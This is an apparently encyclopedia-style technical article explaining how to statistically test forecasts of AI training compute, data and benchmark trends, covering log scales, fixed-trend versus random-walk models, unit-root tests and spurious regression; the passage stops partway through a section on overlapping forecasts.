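# Statistical testing of forecasts of AI compute, data and benchmark trends

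## AI trend forecasts and what it means to test them

An AI trend forecast extends the past growth of a measurable quantity, such as the computation used to train the largest models, to a later date. Testing one means waiting for the outcome, measuring how far off the forecast was, and deciding whether a miss of that size and direction points to a fault in the method or is about what chance would produce. Statisticians have established tools for the last step, but they built most of them for long records, which AI does not have. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US policy research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts (ones whose outcome is now known) among the field's main weaknesses.

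### The series

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The research institute Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run as of July 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used roughly 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models (the leading ones of their day) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

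Training-data size is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text a model learns from. This series has the fewest published figures. Developers of leading models seldom disclose the number, and Epoch AI's dashboard lists a current growth rate for compute and chips but none for data. Much of the forecasting is instead about the limit on available text. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, Epoch AI estimates that the world holds about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text and projects that developers will use it up sometime between 2026 and 2032.

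A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually scored by the percentage that a model gets right. Benchmark scores have no common growth rate. On a typical benchmark, they rise slowly, then quickly, then flatten as models run out of questions to get right. Sarma and colleagues note that scores on leading benchmarks often flatten within two years of release. A single benchmark is therefore nearly useless for tracking long trends.

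The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks to get around this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, chosen to best reproduce 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This puts models and benchmarks on the same scale, even if a model was never tested on a particular benchmark. The ECI is measured in points on a rescaled version of that scale. Its frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) came out, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability.

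METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the time horizon of AI systems, which is how long humans take to complete the software tasks that a system completes with 50% probability. Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Because the time horizon measures human working time, a system with a two-hour horizon usually finishes such tasks in much less than two hours.

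How fast the time horizon appears to be growing depends heavily on the start date. Using the larger task suite it introduced in January 2026, METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, or growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year. Extending the fastest trend for twelve months therefore gives a forecast nearly five times higher than extending the slowest. The newest values are also the least reliable. In May 2026 METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were growing but becoming harder to measure.

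### Why logarithms, and what to do with percentages

Something that grows fivefold a year gains 80% of its current level in the last twelve months. Plot training compute in plain FLOP and everything before the last year or two lies flat along the bottom of the graph, and any measure of forecast error in FLOP depends almost entirely on the most recent models. Taking logarithms fixes this. In base 2, one unit is a doubling, whether from 10²⁴ to 2×10²⁴ or from 10²⁶ to 2×10²⁶, and constant proportional growth becomes a straight line:

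$$y_t = \log_2 Y_t, \qquad y_t = a + g\,t,$$

where $Y_t$ is the quantity at time $t$, $a$ is its starting level in logs and $g$ is the number of doublings per period. A growth factor of $G$ per year is $\log_2 G$ doublings a year, and a doubling time of $12/\log_2 G$ months. For $G=5$ that is 2.32 doublings a year, hence the 5.2 months.

Log errors are also symmetric. In base 2, the error is +1 if the outcome is twice the forecast and −1 if it is half the forecast. As percentages of the forecast, the same errors would be +100% and −50%.

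Percentage scores need a different treatment, because they cannot pass 100%. A straight line through them will eventually predict the impossible, and a point of progress does not mean the same thing everywhere: going from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures, while going from 50% to 51% barely changes it. The usual remedy is the logit, or log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures:

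$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

On this scale the step from 98% to 99% is 0.70, larger than the step from 50% to 60%, which is 0.41. Ho and colleagues built their index on the same idea. They modelled the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as an S-shaped function of the gap between capability $C_m$ and difficulty $D_b$, which in logits is simply

$$\text{logit}(\text{score}) = \alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b),$$

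with $\alpha_b$ a slope for each benchmark. If capability rises steadily, so does the logit, even while the raw percentage speeds up and then stalls. This is also why nobody takes the logarithm of the ECI: it is on a suitable scale already, and its forecast errors are in points.

The choice of scale moderately changes the results of testing real forecasts. In AI 2027, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, AI systems score 85% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, by the end of August 2025. Aaron Staley pointed out that August in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, that the best score was 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario appeared. Progress was 52% of what the scenario required when measured in percentage points, but 45% in logits, which treat the missing ten points as harder to gain.

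Before taking the logit, a benchmark score should be rescaled to the range between the benchmark's floor and ceiling. Guessing gives a model about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, and errors in the answer key can lower a benchmark's ceiling below 100%. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, a score of 40% becomes (40 − 25)/75 = 20%, and its logit moves from −0.41 to −1.39.

Equal steps on a graph are still not necessarily equal steps in ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has a true interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their human completion time rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder after that. Going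 from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A forecast of METR's number can be right or wrong about that number whether or not it measures ability in general. Uneven difficulty along the scale does matter for the assumption of a constant growth rate, because a system improving at an even pace would move quickly through the easy stretch and then appear to slow down.

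### A forecast, scored

Suppose a forecaster in March 2025 wants to predict the longest time horizon of any public AI model at the end of November 2025. The forecast date is March 2025, so the forecast can use only data available by then. The lead time, written $h$, is the number of periods from the forecast date to the date forecast, here eight months. The latest frontier model is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in late February, which has a time horizon of 56 minutes on METR's original task suite. The published doubling time is seven months. Late November is nine months after the model's release, or 9/7 ≈ 1.29 doublings, so the forecast is 56 × 2^1.29, about 137 minutes.

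In late November Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which METR measured at 289 minutes. The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, in logs:

$$e_{t+h|t} = y_{t+h} - \hat{y}_{t+h|t} = \log_2 289 - \log_2 137 \approx +1.08,$$

where $\hat{y}_{t+h|t}$ is the forecast made at date $t$ for date $t+h$. The error is positive, so progress was faster than forecast, by slightly more than one doubling. METR's later, larger task suite has the two models at 60 and 320 minutes, and repeating the sum with those gives +1.13.

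That is a large miss over eight months, but it is weak evidence against the seven-month trend. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 on the original suite ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, which is three and a half doublings, and the forecast falls inside it. Bias is a non-zero *average* error, and a single miss is not enough to distinguish it from chance.

### Three separate questions

Asking whether a forecast was good can mean at least three things, which people often confuse: whether it is biased, whether it is better than some other forecast, and whether its stated uncertainties are right. The errors of two invented forecasters, four each and measured in doublings, illustrate how much the answers can differ.

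| | Errors | Average error | Average size of miss | Stated 90% interval | Outcomes inside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1.0, −0.8, +0.7, −0.9 | 0 | 0.85 | ±1.5 | 4 of 4 |
| Ben | +0.3, +0.2, +0.4, +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.30 | ±0.25 | 1 of 4 |

Ana's forecasts show no bias, while Ben's always predict too little progress. But Ben's are far closer to the truth, which makes them the better choice, perhaps with 0.3 added to each. Ana does better on uncertainty. A 90% interval should contain the outcome nine times in ten, and Ben's contained only one outcome in four, so Ben is overconfident. Ana's contained all four, which would happen about two times in three with well-calibrated 90% intervals, and it would take many more forecasts to show whether Ana's are too wide.

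AI trends often come with an uncertainty interval, but usually for the growth rate. Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold annual growth in training compute has a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold, which reflects uncertainty about the average pace since 2020. Individual models will scatter around the trend line, and the pace itself may change, so an interval for a model trained in 2028 has to be wider than the growth-rate interval alone implies. To check a forecast's uncertainty, one needs an interval for the outcome on a specific date. Ho and colleagues gave something close to this when they extended their capability trend to October 2028 and converted the result to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

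### Where the standard test breaks down

The textbook way to test for bias is the t-test. Take $n$ errors with average $\bar e$ and standard deviation $s$. The standard error of the average, meaning how much it would typically vary from one set of $n$ errors to another, is $s/\sqrt{n}$, and the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar e}{s/\sqrt{n}}.$$

Ben's four errors have a standard deviation of 0.082, so their mean has a standard error of 0.041 and $t$ is about 7.3. This exceeds the two-sided critical value of 3.18, so we reject the hypothesis of no bias at the 5% level.

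That 5% is the test's size, which is how often it rejects a true hypothesis. Its power is how often it rejects a false one. If the actual size is above 5%, the test gives more false alarms than its user expects, and if its power is low, it often misses real faults.

A t-test assumes that the errors are independent and come from a single, stable distribution (roughly bell-shaped if there are few errors). Forecasts of AI progress violate that assumption in ways that affect every method described below.

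The series being forecast have trends, so they are not stationary. A series is stationary if its mean, variance and autocorrelation (the correlation between its values at one time and its values some periods earlier) do not change over time. Log training compute rises by more than two units a year, so it has no fixed mean to test against. Forecast errors are closer to stationary because subtracting the forecast removes the trend, but only as far as the forecast got the trend right. If surprises have permanent effects (a property called a unit root), errors also get larger as the lead time grows, and averaging three-month and three-year errors together mixes quite different distributions.

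Errors are also strongly autocorrelated when forecasts overlap. If someone forecasts twelve months ahead every month, their January and February forecasts share eleven of their twelve months. A breakthrough in June affects both errors, along with those of every other forecast whose span includes June. Over three years this forecaster collects 25 errors, but the record contains only three twelve-month stretches that do not overlap. The formula $s/\sqrt{n}$ with $n=25$ then gives a standard error that is much too small, and the t-test can find bias where there is none. If Ben made his four forecasts in successive months, each for a date a year ahead, his errors may be similar because one surprise was counted four times, and the $t$ of 7.3 then means very little. HAC standard errors correct for this autocorrelation, though they work poorly on short records.

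The available records are short. METR's trend on its January 2026 task suite rests on 11 models that were state of the art on release, and the ECI's faster growth since reasoning models arrived covers barely two years. With only three independent errors, the cut-off for $t$ at the 5% level is 4.30, against 1.96 for a very long record. If errors typically run to one doubling, a forecaster whose true bias is half their standard deviation would be wrong by about 40% on average. A t-test needs about 34 independent errors to have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of that size. Forecasts made one year ahead give only one non-overlapping error a year, so METR's series, which begins in 2019, is far too short to supply 34.

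## Fixed trend or random walk with drift

How far a sound trend forecast can miss by chance depends on whether the series returns to its old trend after a surprise. If a company trains a model with twice the compute that the trend implied, a fixed trend predicts that the next year's largest model will be back near the old line, while a random walk with drift treats the whole series as having moved up for good. On a steadily growing series, the two give nearly the same forecast but very different margins of error, so a single outcome can be a clear failure under one and an ordinary miss under the other.

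### The two models

The fixed-trend model is

$$y_t = a + b\,t + e_t,$$

where $y_t$ is the quantity in logs, $b$ is its growth per period in doublings ($g$ in the earlier formula) and $e_t$ is a random deviation from the line, with mean zero and independent from one period to the next. (Forecast errors have two dates, as in $e_{t+h|t}$, and deviations from the line have one.) Another name for such a series is trend-stationary, because subtracting the line leaves a stationary series.

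The random walk with drift is

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + b + n_t,$$

where $b$ is now the average step, called the drift, and $n_t$ is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation $K$. Adding up the steps from a starting value $y_0$ gives

$$y_t = y_0 + b\,t + \sum_{i=1}^{t} n_i .$$

Both models contain a straight line with slope $b$. The fixed trend adds only the current period's deviation to that line, while the random walk adds the sum of all shocks up to that period.

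Suppose two series, measured in doublings, start at 0 and grow by two doublings a year, except for one unexpected extra doubling in year 5. From year 4 to year 7, the fixed-trend series is 8, 11, 12 and 14, so it is back on trend by year 6. The random walk is 8, 11, 13 and 15, and every later value is also one doubling higher than it would have been without the surprise.

In the cases in between, part of each year's deviation from the line carries over to the next, $e_t = \rho\,e_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, where $\varepsilon_t$ is a fresh shock. After $k$ years, a share $\rho^k$ of a shock remains. After three years, that is an eighth with $\rho = 0.5$ and 73% with $\rho = 0.9$. With $\rho = 1$ shocks never fade, and the series is a random walk with drift, which is the unit root case mentioned earlier.

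A fixed-trend forecast extends a line fitted to all the data, so it starts from the line's current value. A random-walk forecast starts from the latest observed value and adds the average past change for each period ahead. The March 2025 forecast in the previous section combined the two methods, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes, as a random-walk forecast would, but taking its growth rate from a fitted line.

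A fixed trend and a random walk with drift are somewhat harder to tell apart in frontier series, which record the largest or best model so far and so cannot fall. After one unusually large training run, the series stays flat until ordinary models catch up, which makes a temporary shock look permanent during that time.

### How large the errors of a random walk should be

Suppose a forecaster has $m$ past changes, which takes $m+1$ data points. The estimated drift is their average. In the sum of the changes every value except the first and last cancels, so

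$$\hat b = \frac{y_t - y_{t-m}}{m}.$$

The forecast for $h$ periods ahead is $\hat y_{t+h|t} = y_t + h\,\hat b$. The outcome is $y_t + hb$ plus the next $h$ shocks, and subtracting the forecast leaves

$$e_{t+h|t} = h\,(b - \hat b) + \sum_{i=1}^{h} n_{t+i}.$$

The error therefore has two sources, the mistake in the estimated drift, multiplied by the lead time, and the shocks still to come. If shocks are independent, the average of $m$ changes has variance $K^2/m$, so the drift term contributes $h^2K^2/m$. The future shocks contribute $hK^2$. Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

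$$\text{Var}(e_{t+h|t}) = K^2\left(h + \frac{h^2}{m}\right).$$

At short lead times, most of the forecast error comes from future shocks. Uncertainty about the drift contributes equally when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data reach back ($h = m$), and contributes more beyond that.

In practice $K$ is also unknown. The usual estimate is

$$\hat K^2 = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(\Delta y_i - \hat b)^2,$$

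where $\Delta y_i$ is the $i$-th change. If the shocks are normal (bell-shaped), this estimate is independent of both parts of the forecast error, and the scaled error

$$\frac{e_{t+h|t}}{\hat K\sqrt{h + h^2/m}}$$

has a Student t distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. The t distribution has fatter tails than the normal one, to allow for the guess at $K$. A 95% interval is 2.78 standard errors either way with five past changes, 2.36 with eight and 1.96 with very many.

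*The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals* (Sampson, 1991) drew attention to the squared term. If the trend is known, the forecast variance grows in proportion to the lead time for a random walk with drift and stays bounded for a fixed trend. If the trend has to be estimated, both variances grow with the square of the lead time. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) derived the Student t result and used it to pool forecast errors for 53 technologies, in a test that a later section describes. Errors from such different series can be pooled because the scaled error has the same distribution whatever the growth rate, volatility or lead time.

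AI models are released at irregular intervals, so the formula needs a small change. If shocks build up evenly over time, a gap of length $\Delta_i$ between two models adds a shock with variance $K^2\Delta_i$. The estimated drift $\hat b$ is then the total change divided by the total time elapsed, $D$. The estimate of $K^2$ is the sum of $(\Delta y_i - \hat b\,\Delta_i)^2/\Delta_i$ over all gaps, divided by $m-1$. The forecast variance is $K^2(h + h^2/D)$, with $h$ and $D$ in the same units. Covering more years reduces the uncertainty about the drift. Twenty models released over two years give no better estimate of the drift than three models released over the same two years, though they do give a better estimate of $K$.

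### A worked example

Take nine invented yearly values of some quantity in base-2 logs, with the first year set to 0:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 | 12.1 | 13.8 | 16.0 |

The series doubles about twice a year, growing roughly fourfold, which is in the range of recent AI trends. The task is to forecast year 11, three years after the last value.

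For the fixed trend, the average year is 4 and the average value is 8.09. The squared distances of the years from 4 add up to 60, and the products of those distances with the values add up to 118.7. The slope is 118.7/60 = 1.98 and the intercept is 8.09 − 4 × 1.98 = 0.18. Extending the line to year 11 gives 21.9. The squared residuals (the vertical distances of the points from the line) add up to 0.381. Dividing by 7, for nine points less two estimated coefficients, and taking the square root gives a residual standard deviation of 0.233. The slope's standard error is 0.233/√60 = 0.03, and the standard error of the forecast is

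$$0.233\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{9} + \frac{(11-4)^2}{60}} = 0.32 .$$

Under the square root, the 1 accounts for year 11's own deviation, the 1/9 for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope.

For the random walk, the eight changes are 2.4, 1.5, 2.4, 1.6, 2.5, 1.7, 1.7 and 2.2. Their average is 16.0/8 = 2.0, so the forecast is 16.0 + 3 × 2.0 = 22.0. The squared deviations from 2.0 add up to 1.20, so $\hat K = \sqrt{1.20/7} = 0.41$. The drift's standard error is 0.41/√8 = 0.15, and the forecast's standard error is 0.41 × √(3 + 9/8) = 0.84. Both models have seven degrees of freedom, so the 95% interval for each forecast extends 2.36 standard errors on either side.

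| | Fixed trend | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per year, in doublings | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Standard error of the growth | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Forecast for year 11 | 21.9 | 22.0 |
| Standard error of the forecast | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| 95% interval | 21.2 to 22.7 | 20.0 to 24.0 |
| The interval as a factor either way | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| An outcome of 20.9, in standard errors | −3.2 | −1.3 |

Suppose the value in year 11 is 20.9, a little less than half of what either model forecast. Under the fixed trend, the miss is 3.2 standard errors. A miss at least that large in either direction happens by chance about 1.5% of the time, so the forecaster rejects the model at the 5% level. Under the random walk, the miss is 1.3 standard errors, and one at least that large happens more than a fifth of the time. Only the forecaster who used the fixed trend has to conclude that something has changed, although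 both used the same data and made nearly the same forecast.

The gap widens with the lead time.

| Years ahead | Fixed trend, 95% factor either way | Random walk, 95% factor either way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 25 |

At very long lead times, most of the forecast uncertainty in both models comes from uncertainty about the growth rate, so the ratio of their forecast standard errors approaches the ratio of their slopes' standard errors, which is nearly five here.

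The forecasts agree this closely only because the last value lies on the line. If it had been 17.0 instead of 16.0, the fixed-trend forecast for year 11 would have risen to 22.5 and the random-walk forecast to 23.4, because a random walk carries all of a late surprise forward and a fitted line carries only part of it. The choice of model therefore affects the forecast itself whenever the latest AI system is far from the trend.

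Picking the wrong model distorts the interval more than the forecast. If the nine values really came from a random walk with shocks of 0.41, the fitted line's mean squared error at three years would be only about 26% higher than the random-walk forecast's. But the line's true standard error would be 0.95, not 0.32, and an interval of ±0.77 would contain the outcome less than 60% of the time instead of 95%. If the series really followed a fixed trend, the random-walk forecast's mean squared error would be about 57% higher than the line's, but its interval would be far too wide and would almost always contain the outcome.

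Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, derived this asymmetry in general. When a line is fitted to $T$ observations of a random walk, the usual formula understates the standard error of the slope by a factor of about $\sqrt T$. When the series has a fixed trend and the forecaster estimates its growth by averaging its changes, the usual formula overstates the standard error by about the same factor. They checked this on simulated series of 100 periods growing by 2.5% a period. For lines fitted to random walks, the average reported standard error was 0.04 percentage points, while the actual spread of the estimates was 0.51, twelve times as large. For random-walk models of fixed-trend series, the reported figure was 0.71 and the actual one 0.07.

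Even the random-walk interval may be too narrow. Farmer and Lafond found that yearly changes in technology costs tend to have momentum, with a good year more likely to follow a good one. They modelled each change as $b + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$, where $v_t$ is a new shock and $\theta$ is the share of it that recurs a year later, and replaced $h + h^2/m$ by

$$\frac{1}{1+\theta^2}\left[-2\theta + \left(1 + \frac{2(m-1)\theta}{m} + \theta^2\right)\left(h + \frac{h^2}{m}\right)\right].$$

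With Farmer and Lafond's best-fitting value of $\theta = 0.63$, the three-year interval in the example would widen from a factor of 4.0 either way to a factor of 5.6. The approximation is rough when $m$ is as small as 8, and they found that it works reasonably well only above about 15 changes.

### Why a high R² is weak evidence

Forecasters often defend a fixed trend by pointing out how well the line fits. R², the share of a series' variance that the line accounts for, is 0.998 in the example. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) says that METR reported an R² of 0.98 for the line through the logs of its time horizons and interpreted this as strong evidence of exponential growth.

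A random walk with drift produces equally impressive numbers. Any series that grows a lot has a large total variance, nearly all of it due to the growth, so the deviations look small beside it whether or not they fade. For $n$ evenly spaced points from a random walk, R² is typically about

$$1 - \frac{0.8\,K^2}{b^2\,n}.$$

A random walk with the drift and shocks estimated above typically gives an R² of 0.996 over nine points, close to the 0.998 observed. Over fifteen points, a random walk gives 0.98 even if the typical shock is 60% as large as the average growth per period. An R² of 0.98 rules out a series that does not grow, but it does not rule out permanent shocks. A forecaster who relies on it to justify the fixed trend's narrow interval may understate the error margin by a factor of several.

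Regressing one random walk on another often produces a statistically significant relationship even when the two are unrelated. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 periods long, and regressed one on the other. A standard test at the 5% level found a significant relationship in 76 pairs, and the t-statistic would have needed a cut-off of 11.2 instead of 2 to correct this. When they regressed the changes instead of the levels, the test found a significant relationship only 8% of the time. With five unrelated random walks as explanatory variables, the regression in levels was significant 96% of the time, with an average R² of 0.59. They also cited a published regression of British consumption on spending and the money stock, in which R² (adjusted for the number of variables) was 0.99 in levels and −0.03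 in changes.

Training compute, benchmark scores and research spending have all risen since 2019, so regressing any one of them on another will give a high R² and a tiny p-value even if the two are unrelated.

Time can be the unrelated variable in a spurious regression. Nelson and Kang, in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, found that regressing a random walk with no drift on time gives an R² of around 0.44, however long the series. The residuals have only about 14% of the original variation, so the line appears to explain a great deal. Durlauf and Phillips (1986), in *Trends Versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, worked out the mathematics of these spurious trends. Phillips, Wang and Zhang (2019), in *HAR Testing for Spurious Regression in Trend*, showed that, for a random walk with no drift, the ordinary t-statistic for the slope grows with the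 square root of the sample size, so with enough data the slope always appears significant. HAC standard errors slow this growth but don't stop it.

If the series is a random walk, the estimated slope still approaches the true drift as the record gets longer, but the standard error from an ordinary regression is too small. In the example, the fitted slope of 1.98 has a true standard error of 0.15, while regression software would report 0.03. The software's 95% interval for growth is 1.91 to 2.05 doublings a year, but the correct interval is about 1.6 to 2.3. A forecaster who used the narrower interval to test whether later progress matches the earlier rate would too often conclude that the rate had changed.

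A high R² also doesn't show that the growth rate has been constant, let alone that it will stay constant. For example, the series 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 10, 13, 16, starting in year 0, has no noise, but it grows by 1 a year until year 4 and by 3 a year after that. A single line fitted to it has a slope of 2 and an R² of 0.94. Extended to year 11, the line gives 20.2, while the series will reach 25 if it keeps growing by 3 a year.

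Ge and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data on the same 15 frontier models and found that its steepest point had already passed, in June 2025. Its squared error in minutes was less than a tenth of the exponential's, but they acknowledged that the comparison was unfair, since METR had fitted the exponential to the logarithms of the time horizons, while the S-curve was chosen to minimise errors in minutes. Time horizons did not flatten out as the S-curve implied, and by May 2026 they were becoming too long to measure with METR's tasks. The S-curve forecast badly and the exponential did better, but neither result was apparent from how well the curves fitted the data available when Ge and colleagues wrote.

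### Testing for a unit root

It would be convenient if the data could say which model is right. The best-known attempt is the test by Dickey and Fuller. It starts from the in-between model, in which a share $\rho$ of each deviation carries over, and rearranges it as

$$\Delta y_t = c + d\,t + (\rho - 1)\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t .$$

The coefficient on $y_{t-1}$ is negative if shocks fade, because a value above the trend line tends to be followed by a smaller than usual change, and zero if shocks are permanent. The null hypothesis is a unit root, $\rho = 1$, and the test rejects it when the coefficient's t-statistic is sufficiently negative.

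Normal critical values do not apply because $y_{t-1}$ is itself a random walk under the null hypothesis. With a trend in the regression, the 5% cut-off is about −3.4 for a very long series, −3.6 for 25 observations and about −4.2 for the eight changes in the example, compared with −1.6 under the normal distribution. If the changes are autocorrelated, the tester uses the augmented Dickey-Fuller test, which adds earlier changes to the right-hand side of the regression. Each added term uses up one more of the few data points.

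The KPSS test, named after Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin, swaps the hypotheses. Its null is a fixed trend and its alternative is a unit root. The tester fits a line, computes the running totals $S_t$ of the residuals, and calculates

$$\eta = \frac{1}{n^2\hat\sigma^2}\sum_{t=1}^{n} S_t^2 ,$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the estimated variance of the residuals, adjusted for any autocorrelation. Residuals that keep crossing zero have small running totals. Residuals that wander off for years at a time have large ones, and a value above 0.146 rejects the fixed trend at the 5% level.

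Together, the two tests favour a fixed trend for the nine values. The Dickey-Fuller statistic is −5.2, beyond the cut-off of −4.2, so the test rejects the unit root. The KPSS statistic, with no adjustment for autocorrelation, is 0.05, so the test does not reject the fixed trend. The tests give this result because the changes alternate between large and small for the first six years. The values cross the fitted line six times in eight years, which is rare for a random walk.

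The narrow interval may still be too narrow, because a random walk observed with measurement noise also zigzags. An overestimate one year makes the next change look too small. If the yearly permanent shocks and the measurement noise both had a standard deviation of 0.2, consecutive changes would have a correlation of −0.33. The correlation in the example is −0.73, but an estimate from eight changes has a standard error of about 0.35, so the two are compatible. Over three years, those permanent shocks alone would produce errors with a standard deviation of 0.35, which is more than the fixed trend's whole standard error of 0.32. The Dickey-Fuller test also tends to reject too often on such series. A rejection may show only that part of the movement fades, but the narrow interval is valid only if all of it does.

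Tests on most short series are inconclusive. *Nonstationarity I*, a textbook chapter, puts the average estimate of $\rho$ for a true random walk at roughly $1 - 5.3/T$, where $T$ is the number of observations. With 20 annual observations that is about 0.74, so a series whose shocks never fade looks on average like one that loses a quarter of each shock every year. Including a trend makes the bias worse. To keep its false rejection rate at 5%, a unit-root test has to treat such estimates as consistent with a random walk, so it usually misses a series that really does lose a quarter of each shock a year. KPSS has a similar weakness, because over 10 to 30 points a random walk often doesn't move far enough from a fitted line for the test to detect it. Both tests commonly fail to reject, so neither model can be ruled out. Farmer and Lafond judged the random walk by how well it forecast instead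 of relying on unit-root tests, because most of their series were too short.

Diebold and Kilian (1999), in *Unit Root Tests are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, argued that the low power of unit root tests need not matter to forecasters. They simulated series of at least 25 observations, with values of $\rho$ from 0.5 to 1, and compared three strategies: always using the random walk, never using it, and letting a Dickey-Fuller test decide. In small samples with $\rho$ near 1, the test rarely rejected a unit root and so selected the random walk. This usually improved the forecasts, because estimating $\rho$ and the trend from so little data did more harm than wrongly assuming a unit root. Overall, letting the test decide did better than always using the random walk.

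Their argument is sound for minimising the squared error of the forecast, which was its purpose, but the interval matters more when testing a forecast. A forecaster who uses the random walk after the test fails to reject it will at least have a cautious interval. The danger is that a few zigzags in a short series lead the test to reject the random walk, as with the nine values above, and the forecaster then uses the fixed trend's narrow interval.

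A break in a fixed trend can make a series look like a random walk in the standard tests. Perron showed this in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (1989) for a single change in the trend's level or slope. Many long American economic series had seemed to have unit roots, and he could reject the unit root for most of them after allowing for one break, at the 1929 crash or the 1973 oil shock. The noise-free series above, whose growth triples in year 4, shows the effect. Its residuals from a single line fall steadily from +1.8 to −2.2 and climb back to +1.8, a long swing like those a random walk produces. The Dickey-Fuller statistic is −0.5, far from rejecting a unit root, although the series contains no random shocks.

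AI series are prone to such bends. For example, both the ECI and METR's time horizons have grown faster recently. A unit-root test on either full record may therefore point to a unit root when the series really follows a fixed trend whose slope changed once. Perron chose his break dates from known historical events. Choosing them by looking at the data makes it too easy to find a broken trend, so tests for a change of slope, covered in a later section, have to correct for the search.

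### Testing a trend without choosing a model

Some tests of the slope are valid under both models. Vogelsang (1998) built one from the running totals of the series. He multiplied the slope's t-statistic by a correction factor that is close to 1 if deviations from the trend line fade quickly and shrinks the statistic if they have a unit root. He calibrated the shrinkage so that one critical value gives the right false positive rate in both cases.

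Perron and Yabu (2009) estimate $\rho$ from the deviations and set it to exactly 1 if the estimate is within $1/\sqrt{T}$ of 1. They then subtract $\rho$ times the previous value from each value, do the same to the trend, and estimate the slope from the transformed values. With $\rho = 0$ this gives the slope of the ordinary fitted line, with an error of 0.03 in the example, and with $\rho = 1$ it gives the average change, with an error of 0.15. Rounding the estimate up to 1 removes the nonstandard distribution that unit roots cause, so the slope's t-statistic is approximately normal whichever model is true. Any estimate of $\rho$ above 0.8 is treated as a unit root with 25 observations, and any above 0.67 with nine.

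The hypothesis tested can be a specific growth rate instead of no trend, which nobody believes about training compute. For example, to test whether time horizons have kept doubling every seven months, or 1.71 times a year, one can subtract 1.71 doublings from each year's growth and test whether the remaining series has a slope of zero.

The guarantees behind these methods come from approximations for long series, and nine or fifteen points are too few to count as one. Standard corrections for autocorrelation have trouble even when the deviations are stationary. *Further Results on Size and Power of Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Robust Tests* (2017) proved that a large class of such tests performs unsatisfactorily when the hypothesis is about a trend. However, Phillips and colleagues found that one variant, the fixed-b test, keeps its size under control for a simple spurious trend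 if the tester uses the test's own critical values instead of normal ones such as 1.96.

For most AI series the practical alternative is to report both intervals, which in the example are 21.2 to 22.7 for the fixed trend and 20.0 to 24.0 for the random walk with drift. An outcome of 19.5 would be outside both, and the forecaster could reject a continuation of the trend without settling whether shocks fade or persist. An outcome of 21.5 would be inside both and give no reason for doubt. The example's outcome of 20.9 is inside only the wider interval. It counts against the combination of steady growth at two doublings a year and shocks that fade, but the forecaster cannot tell from one miss which of the two assumptions is wrong.

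## Standard errors for overlapping forecasts

The intervals in the previous section are for a single forecast, but testing for bias requires the standard error of the mean of many forecast errors. When forecasts overlap, $s/\sqrt n$ understates this standard error by an amount that depends on how many shocks the errors share. This amount is easy to calculate for an ideal forecaster.

### Why ideal forecasts have correlated errors

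Suppose a series follows a random walk with drift, and a forecaster who knows the true drift forecasts it $h$ periods ahead in every period. The only source of error is the next $h$ shocks:

$$e_{t+h|t} = n_{t+1} + n_{t+2} + \dots + n_{t+h}.$$

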